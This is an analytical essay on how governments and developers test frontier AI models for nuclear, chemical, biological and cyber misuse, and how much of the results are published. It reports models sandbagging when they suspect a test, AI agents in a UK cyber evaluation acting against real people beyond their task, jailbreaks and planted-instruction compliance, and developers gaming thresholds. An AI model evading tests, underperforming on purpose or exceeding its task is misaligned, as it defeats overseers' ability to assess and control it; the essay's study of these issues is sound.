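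Permission matters most for nuclear weapons, because Restricted Data covers only nuclear information. Companies and universities already question models about dangerous chemistry and biology, usually with advice from specialists and some care over what they publish.

### What developers say about testing without secrets

OpenAI has been fairly open about this limit. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a system that browses the web and writes reports, states of the nuclear testing that "we did not use or access any U.S ...". The company repeated the caveats from its o1 tests a few months earlier, including that any comprehensive evaluation would need to involve the Department of Energy.

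OpenAI tested deep research with two sets of questions. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, chosen mainly for their relevance to nuclear nonproliferation. The other had harder questions about expert and tacit knowledge, which is know-how people pick up on the job and seldom write down. Some of that material was sensitive, but none of it was classified. OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but repeated that it could judge only what it could test. It also noted that fissile material is hard to get.

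A model that fails unclassified questions about nuclear engineering is unlikely to manage the classified part of the work, so a low score is evidence of safety. A high score does not show whether the model could also do the classified part. Unclassified tests therefore become less useful as models improve.

By November 2026, OpenAI no longer gave nuclear risk its own heading. The capability sections of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Government specialists may still have tested the model through CAISI. Anthropic has reached a similar position by leaving nuclear testing to the NNSA.

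Amazon relied partly on open tests to assess a smaller model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model's scores for hazardous knowledge fell within the range typical of frontier models. This result only compares the model with other companies' products, so it would not be reassuring if the typical frontier model were dangerous.

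### Comparing the four kinds of weapon

The last column of this table is a judgement, since nobody has published a measurement of the gain.

| Weapon | Where the expertise sits | How much is secret | Likely gain from cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Mainly government weapons laboratories | Most detailed weapon design, but little of the basic science | Large: correct answers, and permission to pursue them |
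| Chemical | Universities and industry, with some in defence laboratories | Little of the general chemistry; some military know-how and threat intelligence | Moderate: the real obstacles and the likely attackers |
| Biological | Universities, companies and health agencies, with some in defence laboratories | Little of the general science; some defence research and threat intelligence | Smaller: mainly the likely attackers |
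| Cyber | Industry, independent researchers and intelligence agencies | Few general methods; many undisclosed flaws, targets and tools | Small for measuring skill, larger for judging what an attack would do |

The findings of uncleared specialists are the best evidence that testing for biological risks requires less secret knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards. In another, OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. That version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent an updated version that refused every such request.

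The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the fault was in a second line of defence. It was still worth finding because a classifier can fail. The testers found it without a security clearance.

Universities can also supply facts that no model has seen. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, a test in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. OpenAI gave the model a description of each experiment and had it estimate the probability that the experiment would support a given hypothesis. The results were private, as unfinished research usually is, and they served part of the purpose in biology that classified measurements serve in bomb design. However, 21 results make a very small test, and OpenAI calls it exploratory.

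The usual view that secret knowledge adds most to nuclear tests and less to biological ones is probably right about marking answers, but it is a less convincing guide to where governments should send their cleared staff. In 2025 OpenAI concentrated on chemical and biological threats because it considered them the catastrophic risks with the lowest barriers to entry. Much of the chemical and biological expertise is public, which helps both uncleared testers and attackers. A cleared physicist may greatly improve the marking of a nuclear answer but hardly change the danger from terrorists, who have no plutonium. A small piece of intelligence about a group with a working laboratory could matter more.

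The DualChem benchmark is a compromise between open and secret testing. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, developed it with CAISI under a research agreement from February 2025. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and its specialists helped set the scope and question categories. Scale's chemists then wrote the questions. Officials can direct such a test towards the right topics without revealing the information that made them consider those topics important, much as the NNSA did with its list of indicators.

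### What the open tests measure

The oldest of the common substitutes is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024. It is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and a separate part on cybersecurity. The chemistry questions cover topics including synthesis, purchasing, purification and deployment. In the standard procedure, the tester counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything.

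WMDP leaves out information too sensitive to publish and tests related knowledge instead, which is why it is called a proxy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons. A student could do well on such a test and still be unable to run the reactions.

Four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored 78.1 to 86.4 per cent on the biology questions and 64.6 to 76.5 per cent on the chemistry questions. The margin of error in chemistry was more than four points either way, so the test hardly separated the best model from the second-best, which scored 73.3 per cent.

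Later tests require more than recall. Amazon also used the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can work out why a complicated virology procedure went wrong. This is closer to the help a struggling laboratory worker would want, but the model still doesn't handle a virus or see whether its advice works.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. On several of the benchmarks, the novices with AI did better than trained experts, according to Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Because it includes the internet-only group, the study directly measures uplift, but only on tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). It did not test whether the same novices could grow anything in a laboratory.

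DualChem tests requests whose purpose is unclear. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed its 600 questions, which cover designing, making and purifying molecules and checking the product. The designers avoided openly malicious requests and artificial attack prompts because real questions about chemistry seldom look like that. DualChem therefore does not measure how a model handles somebody who openly asks for a nerve agent.

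More than 30 models averaged about 50 per cent, and the best reached about 67 per cent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on dual-use tasks without AI and about 48 per cent with it. Sehwag told FedScoop the aim was to measure how much help a novice would get, but chemistry graduates have more training than a novice, and someone with no training might gain more or less.

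Models often identified a question as risky and answered it anyway. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying the risk and refusing, and the models' severity ratings agreed poorly with experts' ratings. Cleared chemists could add threat intelligence to a test like this, but unclassified expertise was enough to expose the problem.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) covers hacking with 1,290 tasks, three for each of 430 software vulnerabilities: analysing the flaw, demonstrating it and writing an attack that exploits it. Its scoring estimates how much a model's answer reduces the work remaining before misuse, which is close to measuring whether the model removed a bottleneck. An open test cannot include flaws that an intelligence agency is keeping secret. The NSA's classified benchmark could include them, although its contents are unknown.

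### When a test stops being informative

Open tests wear out as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this with item response theory, a method that examiners developed for human tests. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question gives about ability is a² × P × (1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question that the model gets right 98 per cent of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information.

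Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks were no longer informative. A harder set still distinguished between the models, and recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks with a theoretical link to real-world risks. An average over the whole collection would partly obscure that progress because it would include questions that every model now answers correctly.

A model that can search the web may also find a published answer and copy it, even if the developer kept the test out of its training data. OpenAI describes models finding solutions to hacking puzzles this way. Government testers avoid this problem by keeping their questions secret, but a company can do the same. Some of the advantage people attribute to classified tests therefore comes from the questions being unpublished.

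### Experts who cannot get the answer out

A weapons scientist can recognise a dangerous answer only if the model gives one. Getting the model to do so, known as elicitation, may require AI engineers to train it further, build software that lets it use tools, and try many different wordings. Even OpenAI, which has many such engineers, treats its results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

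If a model knows 100 dangerous facts, a cleared physicist working through a chat window might draw out 40 and recognise all of them. A team of AI engineers might draw out 90 but identify only a third as correct and dangerous, so it would report 30. If the physicist marked the engineers' transcripts, the result would be 90. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why the best use of scarce cleared reviewers may be to mark answers that others have obtained, wherever the law allows it.

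The reviewers are scarce because few people can have designed nuclear weapons and also have weeks free to question chatbots. The schedule is also tight. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. During the review, it also received new versions to check. A classified team on the same schedule would also have to get each version onto an approved network.

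One accident can use up a government tester's time. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and assigned several teams to improve its security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

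### Models that suspect a test

A reviewer's knowledge is also less useful if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Such behaviour may be getting harder to detect. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested and that this suspicion affected what it did. The company's method linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These were audits of general behaviour, so the figure doesn't show that the model hid any knowledge of weapons. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic hardly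 estimated the direction or size of the changes in the model's choices. Without those estimates, nobody can correct a test result for the effect.

Classified tests may be especially easy for a model to recognise, because few customers ask a long series of expert questions about implosion on a network with no internet connection. If the model responds by deliberately answering worse than it could, it will appear not to know the material. A cleared reviewer might be suspicious if it got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, but could not learn much if its answers were consistently mediocre.

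### The missing comparison

No public study appears to have compared cleared and uncleared reviewers on the same model. The claim that clearances improve assessments therefore depends on reasoning about what the reviewers know. That reasoning is strong for bomb design and much weaker in other areas.

A useful study would test separately how secret knowledge affects questioning a model and marking its answers. In the first part, uncleared specialists would question a model and mark its answers as dangerous or harmless. Cleared specialists would then mark the same transcripts without seeing the first marks. Any consistent difference would come from what the markers knew, since both groups would mark the same answers.

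Raw agreement would flatter the uncleared group if most answers were harmless. Suppose the two groups agree on 90 per cent of answers, and each marks 15 per cent as dangerous. Two groups marking at random in those proportions would agree 74.5 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

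That is decent agreement, but much less than "90 per cent" suggests. The researchers would also have to count the answers that only the cleared group marked as dangerous, because an open test would miss them.

In the second part, cleared and uncleared teams would question the same version of the model for the same number of hours, with safeguards off. Half the teams in each group would have an AI engineer to help with elicitation. A cleared panel would score every transcript without knowing which team produced it. If having an engineer improved the results more than having a clearance did, agencies would have a good reason to change how they staff their tests.

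Biology or chemistry would be the easiest to start with, because uncleared people could lawfully do most of the work. For nuclear weapons, the uncleared teams would have to stop wherever the law required, and transcripts could pass only from them to the cleared group. Even the rate at which the two groups agreed might be sensitive. If the cleared group found many dangerous answers that the uncleared physicists had passed as harmless, publishing the rate would reveal that the model's answers contained something worth looking for.

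## What is published and what is withheld

Few model tests are completely secret, and few are completely public. What there is to know about a test falls into five layers:

- existence: that the test took place
- scope: which model and which risks the testers covered
- method: what kinds of task they set, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored the answers
- verdict: what they concluded
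- detailed results: scores on particular tasks, and the model's answers

People can learn one layer without the others. For example, a company may announce that its model passed a government test without outsiders knowing what the test was. The table shows who can see which layers, as far as public documents and press reports reveal.

| Arrangement | Public | Developer | Other agencies | Congress or Parliament |
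|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | Existence and broad scope | Also high-level metrics and guidance, which amount to a rough verdict | No public rule on sharing since the 2024 memorandum lapsed | No routine report that is publicly known |
| CAISI tests until June 2026 | Something of all five layers for a few models; a total count for the rest | Findings | Findings, through the TRAINS taskforce | The public reports |
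| CAISI tests since June 2026 | Existence and broad scope of the programme | Findings | Findings, through TRAINS | Little: members began asking in August why the reports had stopped |
| NSA tests under Executive Order 14409 | Broad scope only | As much of the assessment as officials think appropriate | The departments that run the benchmark see its method; access elsewhere is unclear | No publicly known answer to senators' questions |
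| UK AISI tests | Scope, method, verdict and some scores for selected models | More detail, including flaws it has yet to fix | Varies by partner | Mainly the public reports |

Congress could in principle see far more than the table suggests. Its members do not need security clearances, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep its two intelligence committees informed of their activities. But in practice the executive branch decides what to send and when, and the committees can't easily ask about tests they don't know about.

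### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its work. In late 2024 it issued reports with its British counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The reports showed what kinds of task the testers had set and how each model compared with others. On one set of hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent.

CAISI's later reports on Chinese models drew more attention. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American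 models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

Even then, CAISI had published reports on only a fraction of its 40 or more evaluations.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

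Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter dated 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. His office released it on 30 June under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd (2026) made a more modest request than the title suggests, asking the two officials to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for anything classified. He argued mostly on grounds of competition, saying that open findings help American researchers and that the DeepSeek reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

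The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and the office is not publicly known to have resumed since. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the White House did not respond to specific questions about the office. Scale AI, an outside partner, published the DualChem benchmark in late October, but an outside benchmark does not replace the government's own assessment of a model.

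CAISI had still not resumed reporting three months after the White House declared its framework complete at the start of August. That is harder to defend than a pause of a few weeks to work out what the order made secret. The order's secret benchmark also covers only hacking, so it doesn't explain why the office should stop reporting on other risks, such as whether a Chinese model will answer dangerous questions about chemistry.

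### The framework nobody outside can read

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that President Trump classified the cyber benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework, in Executive Order 14409, so policymakers expected to read the framework. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

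Some of the contents leaked. People briefed on meetings at the White House the next day told Axios that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. These accounts are anonymous, and the reporters had apparently not seen the document, so the details may be inaccurate.

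OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and commented on it. The White House agreed to their request that the government not interfere with A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a product on different users, according to a Politico report summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most other developers had no chance to comment on the draft. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies attended the briefing (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company that may later build a covered model has to plan for rules that its largest competitors helped to edit.

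The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued four agencies on 1 September and explained why in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Officials had blanked out almost all of the first 20, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

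Then, on 30 October, the government refused to release the framework at all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal, and noted that it came despite an agreement with the non-profit in September. The fullest account of the letter comes from a little-known site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

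| Records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same cyber law; confidential business information |

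The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but in August a White House official referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which Executive Order 13526 allows even after a request has arrived if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. The seven pages may instead quote the secret threshold, or the August official may have spoken imprecisely.

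In its refusal, the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches neither the standard for Secret nor the one for Top Secret, so it doesn't establish the classification level.

The claim about internal deliberation is also open to challenge, since that exemption is meant to protect advice officials give before a decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also requested the framework, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds, and the government is not known to have released the text since.

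The list of withheld records includes messages about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September, and describes them as concerning early access to a covered model. If that description is accurate, officials were already treating at least one model as covered, and clearing organisations to use it, five weeks before they finished writing the rules.

### What developers report about secret tests

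Where an agency publishes nothing, the developer's system card may be the only public evidence of a test. Anthropic's cards have used much the same paragraph about the NNSA since at least May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. In it, Anthropic says "We do not publish the results of these evaluations", but that the results "inform the co-development of targeted safety measures" and that the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance".

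A reader learns from the paragraph that tests exist, what they broadly cover, and that something came of them. But Anthropic describes a partnership that evaluates "our AI models", and doesn't quite say that the NNSA tested the particular model in the card, or did so before its release. A reader of the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026 could not tell whether agency staff had spent a month with that model or had never used it. Anthropic could fix this by adding a date and a model name, without revealing anything that would help someone build a bomb.

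OpenAI's 2025 cards were more informative because the company admitted what it could not test without classified information. The capability sections of its GPT-6.2 card leave out nuclear risk, so they don't show whether government specialists have taken over that assessment or nobody has done it.

### What UK AISI publishes

The British institute has published results about dangerous capabilities from early on, but has varied how much detail it withholds. Its first such update, in May 2024, covered five models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute asked them more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions and reported that several performed about as well as people with doctoral training. It published neither the questions nor the models' real names, so the public could learn how far the technology had advanced but not which companies had made the models.

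Since then it has become more willing to name models, as in its 2026 reports on Claude Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reports on safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, it compared how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's refusals across many harmful requests, in this case about biology. The time rose from about 10 minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. The result is detailed and useful, and it includes no instructions for breaking either model.

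Money partly explains the contrast with the United States. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets, according to the Associated Press. Writing a report that is both clear and safe to publish takes staff time. UK AISI is also more fairly compared with CAISI, which did the same kind of work and published some of it until June, than with the NNSA, because most of what UK AISI publishes comes from unclassified tests. Britain's secret work on AI, in its defence laboratories and at GCHQ, may be just as hard to see as America's.

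### The case for withholding, and the replies

Tests of AI misuse differ from many of the safety tests the US government publishes because some of their readers are the people the testers are worried about. The federal highway safety agency, for example, publishes crash-test data, which helps people choose a safer car without showing anyone a new way to cause a crash.

A detailed result can show malicious readers where to put their effort. Suppose a government reports that a model plans the purification of a nerve agent well but gives poor advice on dispersing it. A group that reads the report knows to rely on the model for purification and recruit a person for dispersal. It also learns what government chemists think is hard. Campus Technology makes a similar point about hacking, that attackers could use a detailed benchmark as a guide to improving their own systems.

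The usual way to keep published results from helping attackers is to give less detail, since a single score averaged over forty tasks reveals little about any one of them. Another argument for publishing is that anyone with access to the model can try the tasks anyway. This is a good argument for hacking, because attackers can see whether an attack worked, but a poor one for bomb design, where attackers lack an expert to mark the model's answers. When a flaw can be repaired, delaying publication until it is fixed is better than publishing less detail. In 2025 CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI described them publicly after fixing them.

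Published questions can also leak into training data, which is a reason to withhold the questions but not the results. UK AISI kept its 600 questions private and published the models' results on them. An agency could also publish a few retired questions so that outsiders can judge their quality.

The argument about gaming the threshold is more interesting. Suppose an agency treats a model as covered if it completes at least 60 of 100 tasks, and that a particular model has a 62 per cent chance on each task, independently of the others. By luck alone it will score below 60 about 30 per cent of the time. If the developer can submit five slightly different versions, and their results are also independent, the chance that at least one of them escapes the label is

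1 − 0.70^5 ≈ 0.83.

A developer that knows the pass mark can stop working to reduce misuse risk once its model passes. It could also train the model to do slightly worse on tasks like those in the agency's tests while leaving its other skills unchanged.

Counting only the first official run would deal with the repeated attempts, whether or not the threshold is secret. Training to the test is harder to prevent, but keeping the tasks secret prevents most of it. And in a voluntary scheme, a developer can avoid the label much more easily by not submitting the model. Keeping the threshold secret probably does more to confuse developers that want to cooperate than to stop those that want to cheat. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told The Daily Signal that nobody understands well what would put a model "in the penalty box". The NSA could describe the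 threshold in a sentence, such as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help", and keep the tasks and the exact score secret.

Finally, firms share more when they can do so in confidence. This is probably the most practical reason, because CAISI depends on companies' goodwill to get a version of a model without safeguards. A company that expected newspapers to report on that version might send only the public one. The trusted-partner messages raise the same concern, since the government told Protect Democracy that it had taken the names from the labs' confidential customer lists.

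The British experience is the best evidence against this argument. UK AISI also relies on consent and publishes results about named models, yet it still gets access to unreleased models and to versions with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with CAISI while it was publishing, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI a week before news of the halt. But these companies may tolerate publication because the reports have been mild, and a seriously damaging one might change their minds. The argument against publishing also doesn't apply to open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which CAISI can test without the developer's cooperation.

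All four arguments concern tests and their results. They are strongest for the most detailed layer and give very little reason to withhold the framework. Nobody could learn how to attack a power station from a list of confidentiality terms, a procedure for choosing trusted partners or the names of the deciding officials. Some passages, such as those on how the government stores models, might help a thief, but officials could black them out. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026), the White House has argued that national security tests may contain classified information. That is a reason to withhold the tests, not the framework.

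Secret rules also have drawbacks. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued in ARI's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* that a rulebook can restrain companies only if outsiders know what is in it. A hospital buying an AI product will not know which tests the model underwent or what counted as a pass, and a small developer cannot tell whether officials treated it like a large one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

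Five Democratic senators proposed a sensible compromise on 3 August. They asked for a public framework, and for unclassified answers to their questions with a classified annex if necessary. The questions included who decides that a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal. An official could answer these three without mentioning any test results.

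### Publishing part of a result

STREAM is the most developed guide to reporting a dangerous-capability test. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. Its six groups of criteria cover what a reader would need to know to judge how good a test was.

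STREAM's headings are a convenient way to see how much the NNSA could publish about a nuclear test, although STREAM does not cover such tests. The right-hand column is a judgement, and an official who knows the secrets might judge some entries differently.

| STREAM heading | What an agency could probably publish about a nuclear test |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The kind of attacker it had in mind, but not the stage of the work that worries it most |
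| Test construction | The number of questions and who marked the answers, but not the questions |
| Elicitation | Nearly everything: the model version, whether safeguards were on, the hours spent and whether AI engineers helped |
| Model performance | A broad band at most |
| Baseline performance | What kind of people the model was compared with, but not their scores |
| Interpretation | A one-sentence verdict, and whether any reviewer disagreed |

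The elicitation row is the most promising. Publishing how long testers spent with a model, and whether its safeguards were off, would help a lot in distinguishing a serious test from a cursory one without revealing weapons information. A finding of no significant uplift would carry some weight if four engineers had spent two hundred hours testing the model with its safeguards off, but not if testers had only spent an afternoon with the public version.

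California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made some disclosure compulsory since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

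Under this rule, a reader at least learns that something is missing and why, which is more than the American public has learned about most classified tests. For example, a developer could write that it had removed two pages of results on nuclear weapons because federal law forbids their release.

SB 53's redaction rule has a large exception, because a developer must explain its redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If a full explanation would reveal a secret, the developer can leave it vague, and a state lawyer without a federal clearance may be unable to check it. The law also doesn't bind federal agencies. Anthropic does not receive the NNSA's detailed results, so it has none to redact, describe or keep for five years.

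## Using a secret verdict in a safety case

After classified review, a developer still has to decide whether to release its model. If it sets out its reasons in a safety case, it has to combine public evidence with a verdict whose basis almost nobody can see. For example, Halyard, the imaginary developer whose model Heron went through the NSA's scheme, wants to offer Heron to the public through its own website. Its only evidence on nuclear weapons is the line "the agency reported no serious concern".

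### A safety case for Heron

Halyard's top claim, C0, is that offering Heron on its own servers, with safeguards switched on, keeps the risk of misuse tolerable. C0 holds only if all five claims in this table hold.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the nuclear risk is tolerable | None given | "The agency reported no serious concern" |
| C2: the chemical risk is tolerable | Heron could help an attacker, but getting past its safeguards takes too long | Red-team hours and filter error rates |
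| C3: the biological risk is tolerable | The same, tested separately | Red-team hours, filter error rates and a report from outside biologists |
| C4: the cyber risk is tolerable | Trusted partners had two months to fix flaws, and safeguards block most attacks | Partners' repair records and the part of the NSA's assessment that Halyard received |
| C5: the four reviews leave no gaps and do not undermine one another | Halyard compared their assumptions | Minutes of Halyard's own review |

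Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to help an attacker. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill and argues that safeguards keep attackers from using it. Halyard makes control arguments for chemistry and biology, but it is unclear which kind of argument the nuclear line is meant to support.

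Inability cases were the usual starting point in 2024, when models were weaker. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one for a widely available system by listing capabilities it must not have and citing evidence that it lacked each. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and UK AISI developed the idea in detail for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They listed ways a model might assist an attack, chose test tasks to represent each, specified how to run the tests and linked the scores to the claim. Test tasks cannot represent kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the researchers relied on monitoring after release for those.

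Heron is too good at hacking for Halyard to use that template, but one criticism of the template also applies to Halyard's nuclear row. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence and leaves out the argument that should connect the two.

The biological row can follow Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that the unguarded model is dangerous and estimates whether its safeguards make misuse too much trouble. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to a weapon. Paid red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the total.

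The developer then converts time into expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards work by stretching the time. If an attacker needs time t with the unguarded model and an extra time E to get the same requests past the safeguards, then

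p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t).

The uplift is R with the guarded model minus R with no model at all.

Suppose two people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and neither could succeed without Heron. With an unguarded Heron, anyone who kept trying for 30 days would have a 1 per cent chance of success, and 60 per cent of attackers would last that long. The expected toll is 2 × 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.01, or 12 deaths a year. If safeguards add 50 days to the time needed for the same chance of success, and only 10 per cent of attackers would last 80 days, the expected toll falls to 2 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and in a real case many would be experts' guesses, but a critic can replace any number that looks wrong and recalculate.

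Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguard failures. Under their plan, the developer keeps red teaming after release and must correct the deployment within a month if it forecasts too much risk. In a simulation with example settings, risk crossed the threshold about three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. They admit that the one-month limit is arbitrary and would be too long if an attacker needed only a few days of help.

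Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar argument for a real system, though mostly in words, because the company thought it could not quantify the risk confidently. It covers the protections Anthropic adds when a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumed that such people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an early version of its classifiers on the first question. Only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours.

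Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to exist on at most one day in every five to ten. A critic might object that one day in five is a lot for someone whose project takes months, but Anthropic responds that jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse. The public version of the report is redacted, but it marks the missing details of the threat models as "internal only", so readers know which step of the argument to discount.

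### Where the nuclear branch fails

Halyard cannot be sure that the agency tested the same version of Heron that it is about to release, and its safety case doesn't claim that the two versions are equivalent. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) dealt with this problem in *Security-Informed Safety*, where they reworked a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump to allow for deliberate attacks. They separated the claim that the evaluated device is safe from the claim that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device, and they warned that equivalence can be tricky to establish after "small" changes to a digital system.

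Anthropic disclosed a mismatch of this kind in 2025. The 339 red teamers had attacked earlier classifiers, while the ones in production were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic warned that the production system might be less robust as a result. Clymer and colleagues accept differences between tested and deployed safeguards if the developer can argue that the test doesn't overstate how well the deployed safeguards work. Halyard can't make that argument without knowing what the agency tested.

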